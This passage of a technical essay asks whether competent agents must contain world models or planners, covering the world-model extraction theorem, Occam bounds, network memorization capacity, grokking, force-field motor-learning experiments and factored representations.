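Each move in the grid has only one possible result. In most of the environments that Richens and colleagues consider, an action can lead to several states, and a world model has to include their probabilities. Their theorem shows how to recover these probabilities from the choices of a competent policy. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other. The policy must observe the current state, choose its actions deterministically and have a failure rate of at most δ for every goal up to depth n. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals that the policy has to achieve in sequence.

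The proof uses goals that force a choice between two incompatible alternatives.

1. Pick a state s, an action a and a possible next state s′. The unknown quantity is p, the probability that a leads from s to s′.
2. Ask the policy to go to s, take action a, return to s and repeat until it has made n attempts. An attempt succeeds if it leads to s′.
3. Let the policy achieve the goal in either of two ways, by finishing with at most r successes or with more than r. Its first action commits it to one of them.
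4. Raise r from 0 to n and note when the policy switches from "more than r" to "at most r".

Because the policy can't change the chance that an attempt succeeds, it only has to judge which alternative is more likely. An optimal policy therefore switches when r reaches the median number of successes. Suppose the chance of success, p, is 0.3 and there are ten attempts. The probability of more than two successes is 62%, and the probability of more than three is 35%, so the policy switches at r = 3. An observer who doesn't know p can infer from the switch that p is between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at r = 30, which places p between about 0.296 and 0.306.

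A less competent policy may choose wrongly when the alternatives are almost equally likely, so its switching point is less exact. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a true probability of 0.3, this gives the following maximum errors.

| Failure rate δ | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 | Depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
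| 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.029 | 0.009 |
| 0.9 | 0.205 | 0.065 | 0.020 |

Even a policy that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals the probability accurately, if it does so on goals with enough attempts. Over thousands of attempts, one alternative is almost certain unless r is very close to the expected number of successes. A policy that chose the other would almost never succeed, so its success rate would fall below a tenth of the best possible.

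The bound is weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the estimate from a policy with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 can be wrong by up to 0.0047, nearly five times the true value. A competent policy can therefore lack accurate information about rare events.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the theorem has no counterpart for policies whose goals concern only the next step. Even if such a policy is optimal, its choices place no useful bound on any transition probability. Suppose the goal in the grid is to be in the cell to the east after one step. Moving east is optimal whether or not there is a wall in the way, because no other move would reach that cell in one step. The policy's move reveals the wall only if the policy also has to find the shortest way round it.

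The theorem requires competence at every goal up to the given depth, but its proof uses only about n either-or goals for each transition. Richens and colleagues tested agents that each failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Longer records produced agents that could handle deeper goals. A simplified version of the extraction procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became competent at deeper goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on perfect reliability, although the environment was very small.

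### Policies that act at random or cannot see the state

A policy that chose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin would achieve at least half the best possible success rate on every either-or goal, but its choices would give no information about p. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to policies that randomize their actions, and therefore requires a failure rate below one half. Under that condition, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

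The same paper also simplifies the goals. An enormous number of sequences of successes and failures satisfy "at most 30 successes in 100 attempts", and each counts as a separate way to achieve the goal. Each simpler goal can be achieved in only two ways, such as r successes in a row or s failures in a row. If p is 0.3, an optimal policy chooses three failures in a row (probability 0.343) over a single success, but a single success over four failures in a row (0.240). These two choices alone place p between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer sequences, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than in the original theorem.

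The theorem still holds when the policy can't observe which state it is in. With no time limit, a policy that moves at random will eventually reach state s and take action a as often as necessary, and each attempt still succeeds with probability p. Only the first action, which selects an alternative, requires judgement. The policy might therefore achieve its goal without being able to detect that it has done so. The paper calls this counterintuitive and notes that a penalty for taking longer might make the theorem false.

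The extension also assumes that goals are defined in terms of the true states. If they are defined only in terms of observations, the transition probabilities may be unrecoverable, as in the case where every state looks the same. Nayebi reaches a similar conclusion for policies that observe the world only partly. Different hidden dynamics can lead to the same observable behaviour, so low regret alone isn't enough to recover the transition probabilities.

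For fully observed environments, Nayebi replaces the limit on the failure rate for every goal with a limit on the average shortfall across the either-or tests. If the average shortfall is 1% and each test has 10,000 attempts, the average error is at most about 0.03. Longer tests reduce only part of this error, because a policy with a low average shortfall may still get some tests completely wrong.

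### How much does one reward reveal?

The goals in the extraction theorem require an agent to count successes. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, call these goals unnatural and note that succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. They ask instead what an observer learns about an environment from a policy that is optimal for a single reward.

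The environment has n states and m actions. The observer initially considers every set of transition probabilities equally likely, and then learns which policy is optimal. The policies are deterministic and respond only to the current state, so there are m^n of them. The proof has three steps.

1. Take any two policies. In each state where they choose different actions, swap the effects of those two actions. An environment where one policy was optimal becomes an environment where the other is optimal.
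2. Swapping doesn't change the volume of a set of environments, so every policy is optimal in an equal share of them.
3. Ties between policies occur only in a set of environments with zero volume. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possibilities to exactly 1/m^n of the original space, which provides n log2 m bits of information.

With 20 states and 5 actions, as in the experiment above, that is about 46 bits. An environment of this size has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so 46 bits leave them almost entirely undetermined. The result holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere, whether the agent maximizes its total reward over a fixed period, its long-run average reward or a sum that discounts later rewards.

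The formula holds even when only the next state's reward counts, provided the agent may start in any state. This is compatible with the finding that next-step goals place no bound on transition probabilities. Learning that action a leads to a higher expected reward than action b provides one bit of information, but each separate probability could still have almost any value. The number of bits therefore doesn't determine how much of a usable world model an observer could reconstruct.

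The result doesn't distinguish a model from a lookup table either. A table with one action for each of n states also takes n log2 m bits. Every policy is equally likely to be optimal, so the average optimal policy has no program shorter than its table, apart from a small constant. The result therefore concerns worlds where optimal policies are typically not compact, and where every bit in the table is information about the environment.

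The formula doesn't hold for more orderly environments. If the policy in the grid always had the same goal, the formula would give 20,000 bits for 10,000 cells and four moves, more than twice the 9,300 bits needed to describe the walls. The proof requires the actions in each state to be interchangeable before the observer learns anything, but in the grid a move east can never lead west. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form the information takes inside a policy. They leave policies with memory, stochastic policies and suboptimal policies to future work.

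### Regulation as compression

The extraction theorem and its variants each use a procedure or a counting argument suited to particular goals. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, looks for a general link between success and shared information. The world W and the regulator R are two programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. The world's output is a string, such as the temperature of a room at each step. Ruffini measures the regulator's success by how much simpler it makes this string:

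Δ = K(output with the regulator off) − K(output with the regulator on).

A thermostat has a positive Δ if the temperature drifts with the weather when the thermostat is off and follows a regular pattern when it is on. Nobody can compute K exactly in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper bound.

In Ruffini's sense, a regulator contains a model of the world if the two programs share information. The amount they share is

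M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R),

where K(W,R) is the length of the shortest program that produces both. M is therefore the number of bits saved by describing them together. This is a much weaker requirement than the one in control theory's internal model principle. Under certain conditions, that principle says that perfect regulation requires a controller to include a working copy of whatever generates the disturbances. A simple on-off thermostat contains no such copy, but Ruffini counts it as having a very compressed model of the room.

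The main theorem concerns an observer who sees the output x and considers which pair of programs produced it. The observer's prior probability for a pair halves with every extra bit in the pair's description.

1. After seeing x, the observer gives a pair (W, R) that produces it a probability of about 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)).
2. By the definition of M, K(W,R) equals K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R).
3. With the regulator off, the world produces its output alone, so K(W) is at least the complexity of that output, up to a constant.
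4. The pair's probability is therefore at most C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ − K(R)), where C is a constant.

Ruffini drops K(R) from the exponent, which leaves a looser bound of C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ). If Δ is 1,000 bits and the programs share 900, this bound is C × 2^(−100). Ruffini concludes that when Δ is large, the regulator and the world are exponentially unlikely to share little information.

These probabilities are an observer's degrees of belief about what produced a single string, given a preference for short programs. They aren't frequencies among real regulators, and a particular successful regulator may share little information with its world. Suppose a room's temperature follows a million bits of unpredictable weather unless a vent is shut, and the regulator signals "shut" at every step. The temperature becomes constant, so Δ is about a million bits. But the regulator's program is perhaps a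 few dozen bits long, so it can share at most that much information with its world.

The term that Ruffini drops, K(R), explains why the theorem doesn't exclude this case. M(W:R) can exceed K(R) by at most a small correction, so the two terms can at best cancel in the full bound. Sharing more information requires a longer regulator, which lowers the probability by at least as much as the sharing raises it. But if two explanations have equally long worlds and equally long regulators, the one whose programs share more information has the shorter joint description, and each extra shared bit doubles its probability.

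Ruffini also argues that a successful regulator behaves as if it had an objective and a planner, but does not claim that the regulator contains a modular planner. Any deterministic regulator has a "planner" in Ruffini's sense, because it maps histories to actions.

### Does pressure for short programs favour search?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives a more direct argument for an internal planner. The paper uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a learned program that itself searches for good outputs according to some objective. It suggests that training methods generally favour simpler programs, and that a program which searches is a highly compressed version of the policy it follows, because it only has to store how to search, not what the search would find in each case.

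The paper's example is a program that receives a maze and must output a path through it. If the maze is long and complicated, a list of every turn takes many bits, while a general maze-solving program is fairly short. Strong pressure for a short description might therefore produce a program that can solve every maze, even if training used only one.

In this example the program receives the maze as input, so it doesn't have to store it. The grid policy's input doesn't include the walls, so a program that searches for routes has to store them, which takes about 9,300 bits. That is still tiny compared with the table, but a simple rule is sometimes another option. If the grid had no walls, the rule of matching the goal's column and then its row would probably be shorter than any search program. The paper gives tic-tac-toe as a game that simple rules can play perfectly without search. Pressure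 for short descriptions favours search over a list of its results, but it may favour another short rule over both.

The paper also argues from breadth, using a toy model. Training applies a total of P bits of optimization, which it can use either to tune the policy for particular situations or to find a program that optimizes for itself. There are N situations, each requiring a completely different policy. If the program performs x bits of optimization whenever it acts, and training needs f(x) bits to find such a program, then the total optimization applied to each situation is

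(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose that each bit of search uses 10,000 bits of training. With 100 situations, adding one bit of search takes away 100 bits of tuning from each situation, so tuning is better. With a million situations, it takes away only a hundredth of a bit from each, so search is better. This result depends heavily on the assumption that each situation needs a completely different policy, which leaves out compressed regularities that let one piece of tuning serve many situations.

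Pressure for speed, by contrast, favours stored heuristics over search, as *Risks from Learned Optimization* also recognizes. A program that searches repeats the work at every decision, while stored heuristics require most of the work only once, during training. The paper notes that developers of many models use far more computation to train them than to run them, which favours a network of finely tuned heuristics. The main exceptions it gives are chess, Go and shogi, where the best programs in 2019 combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search.

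In the grid with scattered walls, the longest routes take about 200 steps, so the simplest search makes about 2 million cell updates for each move, while the table needs one lookup. Suppose a scoring rule takes the length of the program and adds a penalty for each update. The table would score better than the search only if the penalty were more than about 100 bits per update. With a smaller penalty, the search could still score worse than intermediate designs, such as the map of regions, that are shorter than the table and faster than the search.

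It is also unclear how closely real training resembles either kind of selection. *Risks from Learned Optimization* considers the shortest program for a task more likely to be an optimizer than a program produced by ordinary machine learning. Most training methods improve a network through small local changes, which may never lead to a particular program, however short.

### Distance from an ideal agent

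Altair's hoped-for theorem needs a measure of how agent-like a program is, and one suggestion is to use its distance in bits from an ideal agent. If A is a program that explicitly maximizes a utility function, the distance from A to a policy's program is the length of the shortest instructions for turning A into that program. The argument is that very few programs of a given length behave like A, so a program that does, and is only slightly longer than A, is probably A with a few changes and therefore has the structure of an agent. The person who suggested this conceded that the argument needed about 200 pages of clarification.

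One difficulty is that every short program is close to A. The instructions can write out the new program without using A, so a 100-bit rule is never much more than 100 bits away. Even a simple rule like "Stay against the left wall" would count as very agent-like. One could avoid this by measuring how many bits A saves in describing the program, which is the information they share.

A harder problem is that the instructions can run A for any length of time. Suppose A is the grid's planner together with its wall list. "Run this for every pair of position and goal, and list the moves" might take a few hundred bits, yet it turns the planner into the 200-million-bit table. By this measure, the table is almost identical to the planner. A limit on the program's length would exclude the table, but not every compact program that short instructions can derive from A, and some of those may work quite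 differently from A.

### Why a nearly shortest program need not have two parts

The planning bound describes a program with two parts, a model and a planner. The bounds aren't precise enough to show that a policy's program of about that length has the same parts. In the grid, they place K(policy) between about 9,300 bits minus the length of the recovery procedure and about 9,300 bits plus the length of the planner. That range is wider than the length of the planner, so a program length within it doesn't show that the program contains a planner. For the same reason, the bounds are most informative when the environment takes far more bits to describe than the planner does, and even then only about the environment.

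The shortest program may also not keep the parts separate, because sharing code can make it shorter. A description of the grid and a route-finder, for example, might both need a routine that lists a cell's neighbours, which two independent parts would have to store twice. The shortest program might not store a recognizable list of walls either. Since walls are rare, a program can save space by numbering the possible layouts, most likely first, and storing only the number of the right one. That number takes about 9,300 bits, and no single bit corresponds to a particular wall.

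A program can also contain a model and a planner without using them when it acts. With a few extra instructions, the grid program could compile its table of moves at startup, erase the walls from memory, and only then start receiving goals.

A more realistic example is a chess program that learns by playing against itself. Suppose 50,000 bytes of code train a network with a billion parameters, using no outside data and always producing the same result. The description length of the trained player is then at most about 50,000 bytes, because a program could repeat the training and then start to play. The network that chooses the moves takes about a billion bytes to store. It might look ahead or recognize good moves from the pattern of pieces. Both are consistent with the same short description, so we can't tell from K whether a policy uses the information that an observer can recover from it.

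## What does success in untrained situations add?

A tester who can't look inside a policy can still try it in situations that weren't in its training. People use the results in two arguments. The first is that a small policy that fits its training examples should also do well in new situations. The second is that a policy that does well in new situations can't just have memorized the old ones, so it must contain something that reflects how its environment works. A theorem supports the first argument under strict conditions. The second rests on experiments, and some of the best known involve people moving a robot's handle.

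### A guarantee for short rules

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in *Occam's razor* (1987) that a fast method of finding a nearly shortest rule to fit any set of observations is also a fast method of learning. They used Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of learning, which requires the learner to find, with high probability, an approximately correct rule.

The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose someone draws m training situations independently from some distribution and marks the right action in each. A rule's error is the probability that it picks the wrong action in a new situation from the same distribution.

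1. Take one rule whose error is greater than ε. It gets a single example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most 2^b rules of b bits. The probability that any rule among them has an error above ε and still fits every example is therefore at most 2^b e^(−εm).
3. Set this probability equal to d and solve for ε.

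So with probability at least 1 − d, every rule of b bits that fits all the examples has an error of at most

ε = (b ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m.

If a rule of one million bits fits 100 million examples and d is 0.01, then b ln 2 is about 693,000 and ln(1/d) is less than 5, so the error is at most about 0.7%. Greater confidence barely raises this bound, since lowering d to one in a billion adds only 16 to the numerator.

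With one million examples, the same rule would have a bound of 69%, which is worse than tossing a coin between two actions. A table of yes-or-no answers to those examples would also take about a million bits. The guarantee is therefore useful only for rules much smaller than such a table, and counting answers already excludes memorization for rules that small.

Rules that make some mistakes in training get a weaker guarantee. A version based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, adds the square root of ε/2 to the rule's error rate in training. In the case with 100 million examples, that adds about 5.9 percentage points.

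### Which rules and which situations does it cover?

The proof depends on how many rules there are, not on what they do. It applies equally to a planner with a wall list, Chapman's block-stacking routine and a policy that always moves east, provided they fit the examples. It can even apply to a lookup table. If training repeatedly draws the same 1,000 situations, a table with one of four actions for each takes 2,000 bits. After 100 million examples, the bound puts its error below 0.002%. The table will do well because the later situations are the same ones it saw in training.

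*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) disputes the common idea that such results explain or prove Occam's razor, partly because the proof works just as well for long programs. Before seeing any examples, someone could pick about a million programs at random, each a billion bits long. If one of them fitted all the examples, the bound would apply with b = 20, because 2^20 is about a million. The guarantee comes from having few candidates, and limiting their length is only one way to keep the number down. The candidates, or the language that measures their length, must also be fixed before anyone sees the examples. Otherwise someone could invent a language in which a favourite rule takes one bit.

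Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, recounts a partial converse that Board and Pitt proved in 1990 for classes of rules that allow lists of exceptions. If a learner can master such a class in Valiant's sense, then some method can also find short rules that fit its examples. The method takes a rule that is nearly always right and attaches a list of the few training examples it gets wrong. Keinath-Esmail strengthens the theorem so that the length of the result no longer depends on the required confidence. At least for these classes, then, successful learning implies that the training answers were compressible. The compressed version is a rule plus a short list of exceptions, but the theorem does not specify what kind of rule it is.

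The bound also requires the new situations to come from the same distribution as the training examples. Suppose the grid has no walls and, in training, the goal is never west of the policy's position. The rule "move east if the goal is to the east, otherwise move north or south towards it" is always right in training, and it is shorter than a rule that also covers goals to the west, so a preference for short rules would select it. As the bound predicts, it will succeed with new goals from the training distribution, but it will never reach a goal to the west.

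Gaps in training can be much less obvious than this. If every training goal is at least two steps away, the bound gives no guarantee for the 39,600 pairs of neighbouring cells, which the procedure for recovering the walls relies on.

*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* points out that results of this type also assume noiseless and independent examples. An agent's experiences are rarely independent, because each situation depends on what the agent did in the previous one. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of decisions. A policy that errs in 0.7% of its decisions, independently each time, will complete a route of 200 moves without an error only about a quarter of the time. An error may also take the agent somewhere its training never covered.

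### How much can a network memorize?

Applying the bound to a neural network means deciding how many bits the network contains. A billion 16-bit weights take 16 billion bits to write down, and with that figure the bound guarantees nothing until there are more than 11 billion examples. Ruling out a lookup table requires a different number, the amount of arbitrary information that training can store in those weights, which is much smaller.

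Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorization by training networks on random data, which has no general patterns to learn. The networks had the same design as GPT-2, an early language model, and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Each example was a sequence of 64 symbols drawn at random from a set of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to record the sequences with the help of the network's predictions. The amount the network had memorized is the number of bits this saves compared with recording them unaided.

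The networks memorized small sets of sequences completely. As the sets grew, the number of memorized bits rose, then leveled off at about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. One network of 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 memorized bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, because training may not produce the weights that would store the most.

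Other methods give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range at two to four bits per parameter, with an earlier estimate from invented facts at the lower end. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 bits in networks with two layers. The number evidently depends on the design, the data and the training, so researchers need to measure it for each type of network. For the grid with walls, though, all of these figures lead to the same conclusion. Even at four bits per parameter, a network of one million parameters could store only about four million bits, or 2% of the table of moves, so if it were always right, it could not be using that table.

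Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real text, where a network can either memorize passages or learn patterns that many passages share. They measured memorization by how many fewer bits a network needed to encode a training passage than a larger reference model did. With more training text, memorization rose until the network's capacity was full, and then fell. The network's predictions of new text began to improve only at about that point. With very large training sets, the networks could still continue some training passages word for word, but no more often than passages they had never seen, so reproducing a text does not prove that a network memorized it.

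Morris and colleagues suggest that generalization may arise during training because a network that can't store its examples separately has to share information between them. This is the compactness argument's third premise applied to training. Their experiment doesn't isolate the cause, since a larger training set also gives a network more evidence about the patterns in text.

### Networks that generalize with room to spare

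If networks generalized only because they lacked room to memorize their examples, a network with enough room should memorize them. Song and Ye tested this with division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around to 0 on reaching a prime p. With p = 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Song and Ye trained small networks on a random half of all possible divisions and tested them on the other half.

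This task has been standard since 2022, when researchers described grokking, in which small networks learned their training answers quickly but only much later started to get right the answers they hadn't been trained on. Song and Ye wanted to know how large a network must be before that delay appears.

For p = 113, the training half contains 6,328 answers, which would take about 43,300 bits to store if they were random. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to memorize them. The smallest networks that got nearly everything right in both halves had slightly fewer. By Song and Ye's measure of capacity, these networks were too small to have stored even the answers they trained on, so they must have found something more compact, which agrees with the theory of forced sharing.

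Somewhat larger networks could store all the training answers and still generalized without delay. Only even larger networks consistently memorized first and generalized later. Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing and generalizing. They measured how many passes through the data a network took to memorize the same quantity of random answers, and compared this with the number it took to generalize on the real task.

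Memorizing gets faster as spare capacity increases. According to a formula fitted to the measurements, a network needs about 3,100 passes to memorize answers that would fill half its capacity, but only about 37 for answers that would fill a tenth. Generalizing also gets faster in larger networks, but less steeply, so generalizing finishes first in small networks and memorizing finishes first in large ones.

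Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which a consistent delay began, but was typically about 48% too high. Song and Ye's formulas also implied that no network of any size would consistently show a delay for primes above about 168. They found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The evidence comes from one family of small networks on one kind of task, and the formulas needed recalibrating whenever the training settings changed.

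These results make a network's size weaker evidence of how it works. A network too small to hold a lookup table can't be using one, but a larger network may still have learned a general method. A table of the training divisions has no entries for the withheld half, so a network that gets those right is doing more than looking up its training answers, regardless of its size. However, every number in the withheld divisions appeared in training, and recombining familiar parts is a special kind of novelty that needs its own tests.

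### Reaching through a force field

Researchers studying human movement used success in untrained situations as evidence about internal structure long before these experiments on networks. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), in *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, asked eight people to hold the handle of a small robot and move it to targets 10 centimetres away in eight directions. The robot's motors could push on the hand with a force that depended on the hand's velocity. For example, a hand moving to the right at half a metre per second met a force of about 7.5 newtons, partly against the movement and partly to one side. A hand at rest met no force, so people couldn't tell before they moved whether the motors were on.

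At first the forces bent people's paths into hooks. Over the course of 1,000 practice movements, the paths became nearly as straight as they had been with the motors off. People might have learned which forces to expect and pushed against them, or they might have tensed opposing muscles to stiffen the arm, which would resist any disturbance. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi calculated that tripling the arm's normal stiffness would have been enough to straighten the paths.

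To tell these explanations apart, the experimenters left the motors off in about one movement in ten. A stiff arm would have moved straight, but the paths curved the opposite way from the first errors, roughly as mirror images. These curves, called aftereffects, grew with practice.

Aftereffects alone don't rule out a table that lists the force at each position and velocity the arm has visited. So Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi moved their subjects to put the targets further to the left, in an area where the subjects had never felt the forces. The shoulder and elbow were at very different angles there, typically 60° and 145° instead of 15° and 100°. With the motors off, the subjects' paths curved in this area too. A table covering only the practised states and their close neighbours would have had no effect there, so Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi rejected that explanation.

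They also tested how the learning carried over to a new area, using two force fields they had designed to be almost identical in the practised area (a correlation of 0.99) but nearly unrelated in the new one (0.12). One field exerted the same force on the hand wherever the hand was. The other exerted the same turning forces on the joints, so the force on the hand changed with the arm's posture. Half the subjects practised with each field.

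In the new area, both groups did better in the field defined by the joints. One typical subject had practised with the field defined by the hand, but in the new area this person's paths correlated more closely with normal paths in the unfamiliar joint-based field (0.91) than in the hand-based one (0.62).

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi compare this with stirring a can of paint. Anyone who understands paint expects to feel the same resistance wherever the can stands. Their subjects did not generalize in that way, even when it would have been right. The learning carried over because the subjects used the same joints and muscles in both places, and the researchers describe this type of generalization as a side effect of the body's mechanics. So a learner can perform well in an untrained place because of how it stores its corrections, even without an accurate idea of the environment.

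Their "internal model" also differs from a world model as defined here. They specify that it models the ideal controller for the arm, not the arm itself. It supplies the force needed for a desired movement in a given state. This mapping contains information about the environment, since the field's forces shape it, but it doesn't have to predict what would happen if the person pushed differently. It could be a compressed regularity, because the field is simple enough that four numbers and the hand's velocity determine the force.

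The transfer also doesn't exclude every kind of table. A table that stored forces by joint velocity alone, ignoring the arm's position, would still apply in the new area wherever the joints moved at familiar speeds. Under Harwood's definition it wouldn't be a lookup table, because many situations share each entry. But it is much closer to a table than to a description of the environment that supports planning.

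### Familiar forces in a new order

Another form of memorization would store the forces as a sequence and replay them as the arm moves. Conditt, Gandolfo and Mussa-Ivaldi (1997), in *The Motor System Does Not Learn the Dynamics of the Arm*, tested this by changing the type of movement. As Shadmehr and colleagues (2005) describe the experiment, people practised straight reaches in a force field and then drew circles. Replaying the forces from a straight reach would not help someone draw a circle. But the circles showed aftereffects, so people had learned to associate forces with states of the arm and could use those associations in a new order.

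Conditt and colleagues found this transfer between movements that passed through the same regions of the field, so the sequence in their test was new but the states were largely familiar. A table with one entry for each state would pass this test but fail the one in the new area. Each experiment therefore excludes only one form of memorization.

Conditt and Mussa-Ivaldi (1999), in *Central representation of time during motor learning*, studied forces that depend on time. In a straight reach, the hand speeds up and slows down in much the same way every time, so its velocity is closely tied to the time since the reach began. A force that depends on time can then feel like one that depends on velocity, and someone could compensate for either by learning the other. When the hand draws a circle, velocity and time are no longer linked in this way. *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements*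 reports that people who trained with each kind of force and then drew circles showed a bias towards learning a dependence on velocity rather than time. Both rules fitted the practice reaches, and the learners' own bias favoured one of them. In the wall-free grid, a preference for short rules likewise selected a rule with no instruction for going west.

### How far does the learning spread?

Later work found that this kind of learning often doesn't spread far. Mattar and Ostry (2007) cite a 1996 study by Gandolfo and colleagues in which the benefit of practice dropped sharply outside the practised directions. Goodbody and Wolpert (1998) note the contrast with the earlier results. The effect fades quickly with distance when people learn only two movements, but carries over to other places when they learn a whole region.

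Rezazadeh and Berniker (2019), in *Force field generalization and the internal representation of motor learning*, trained eight groups of people, each in a single direction, and tested each group in the other seven. The transfer was local in every group. It also differed between the left and right of the trained direction, and the difference followed no consistent pattern even after they corrected for changes in how strongly the arm resisted being pushed.

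On the other hand, Donchin and colleagues (2003) list studies in which the error from a single movement influenced later movements in other directions, in other postures and with the other arm. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because an influence can be widespread but weak at a distance. Shadmehr and colleagues propose a structure that could produce both, in which the brain adds up the contributions of many elements. Each element responds most strongly to one direction of movement, and the position of the limb scales the response up or down. Practising one direction would then change the forces for similar directions across a wide range of positions.

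If that account is right, people neither store a separate force for each state nor learn the four numbers that define the field. A learner who had inferred those numbers would perform equally well in every direction. People in these experiments behaved more as if they were smoothing over a set of examples. They looked most like learners of a general law after practising throughout a region, when most new cases were close to a practised one in the respects that mattered.

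Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022), in *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, question whether people learn the forces at all. If people adapt by changing the commands they use to reach a given goal, the first disturbed paths and the later aftereffects should be mirror images. In their experiment, the mirroring was absent or much weaker than computational models had predicted. They suggest that people may instead change their goals, as if aiming at a shifted target. Someone who expects to drift right can aim left without estimating the force, and will miss to the left when the force disappears. This would explain an aftereffect, but it would explain the transfer to new areas and to circles only if the shifts in aim also carried over to unpractised movements.

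### What a new situation can reveal

Success in a new situation shows that the policy responds to something the new situation shares with the practised ones. This could be the movement of the joints in the force field, and it is a rule of arithmetic in modular division. How much a tester can learn from this success depends on which other shared features they have removed, because the policy might have relied on any of them.

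Suppose someone trains a policy for the grid with walls on all but a random 1% of the 100 million pairs of position and goal. For nearly every withheld pair, the training data will include the same position paired with neighbouring goals. Neighbouring goals often require the same first move, so a policy that copied the move for the nearest goal in the training data would usually be right. In many layouts of scattered walls, a policy that was little more than a table with the gaps filled in this way would pass a test on the withheld pairs with an average score of well over 90%.

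A harder test withholds every goal in a block of 20 by 20 cells, which removes 4 million pairs. When the policy is far from the block, it can still copy its moves for the nearest practised goal, because the whole block lies in roughly the same direction. Copying fails inside the block, where the right move depends on walls close to the goal. The policy could have learned about those walls only from routes that crossed or left the block on the way to other goals. If it still made the right moves there, it would have to be using information about particular walls for goals it had never practised. It might search a list of walls or use a shortcut that training had built from the same routes, and its score would be the same either way.

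## Must a compact representation be factored?

A policy that makes the right moves for goals it never practised has compressed something about its environment. According to the fifth premise of the compactness argument, the result is a factored representation. People use the word "factored" for at least three different properties of a policy:

- Factored behaviour: the policy's actions depend on each variable in the right way, whatever the values of the others.
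- Readable factors: someone who inspects the policy's internal state can work out the value of each variable.
- Separate mechanisms: different parts of the policy store and update different variables, so a change to one part affects only one variable.

A policy can have factored behaviour without separate mechanisms, even if it is very small.

### Two variables in one scrambled number

Suppose a robot moves around an open floor with ten rows and ten columns, each numbered from 0 to 9. It tracks its position by counting its steps, and someone may ask for its row or column at any moment. The robot could store its position as two digits, one for the row and one for the column, so that 34 means row 3, column 4. A step east then adds 1, and a step south adds 10.

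A second robot multiplies this number by 23, divides by 101 and stores the remainder. For row 3, column 4, the product is 782 and the remainder is 75. No two positions have the same remainder, so the code loses no information. A step east now adds 23 and a step south adds 28, and the robot subtracts 101 whenever the total passes 100. To report its row, the robot multiplies the stored number by 22 and again takes the remainder after dividing by 101, which turns 75 back into 34.

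| Event | First robot stores | Second robot stores |
|---|---|---|
| Start at row 3, column 4 | 34 | 75 |
| One step east from the start | 35 | 98 |
| One step south from the start | 44 | 2 |

Both robots always give the right answer, and each needs exactly 100 internal states. The second robot's program is only a few instructions longer. But if a fault adds 1 to the stored number, the first robot gets only its column wrong, while the second gets both row and column wrong, because its number becomes 76, which decodes to row 5, column 6. The second robot has factored behaviour and readable factors, but its row and column share a single mechanism.

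*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this situation in general terms. It groups representations that produce the same outputs into classes. Two members of a class can agree on everything an observer sees yet respond differently when someone intervenes.

A limit on program length rules out most scrambled codes. There are 100! ways to match 100 positions with 100 codes, and specifying one of them takes about 525 bits. Running a robot's program at every position reveals its code, so a program that uses a typical code must be about that long. For the corridor with ten lights, a typical way of labelling the 1,024 patterns takes about 8,800 bits, and this figure more than doubles with each extra light. So if a policy that tracks many variables has a short program, some short rule must translate its internal code into the separate variables. But multiplying by 22 is such a rule,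 so we can't infer from program length alone that the mechanisms are separate.

A claim about readable factors also has to specify the decoder, since in this example a table of 100 entries would let someone read the row from any code. Researchers therefore often require a linear readout, which estimates a variable as a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. A linear readout can recover the row from the first robot's digits but not from the second's.

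*Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of ways to score factored representations, distinguishes two further properties. A representation is modular if each part responds to only one factor, and compact if each factor takes up as few dimensions as possible. These properties can conflict. An angle fits in one number, but that number jumps from 360 back to 0 after a full turn. Storing the angle's sine and cosine avoids the jump but takes two numbers.

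### What separate storage saves

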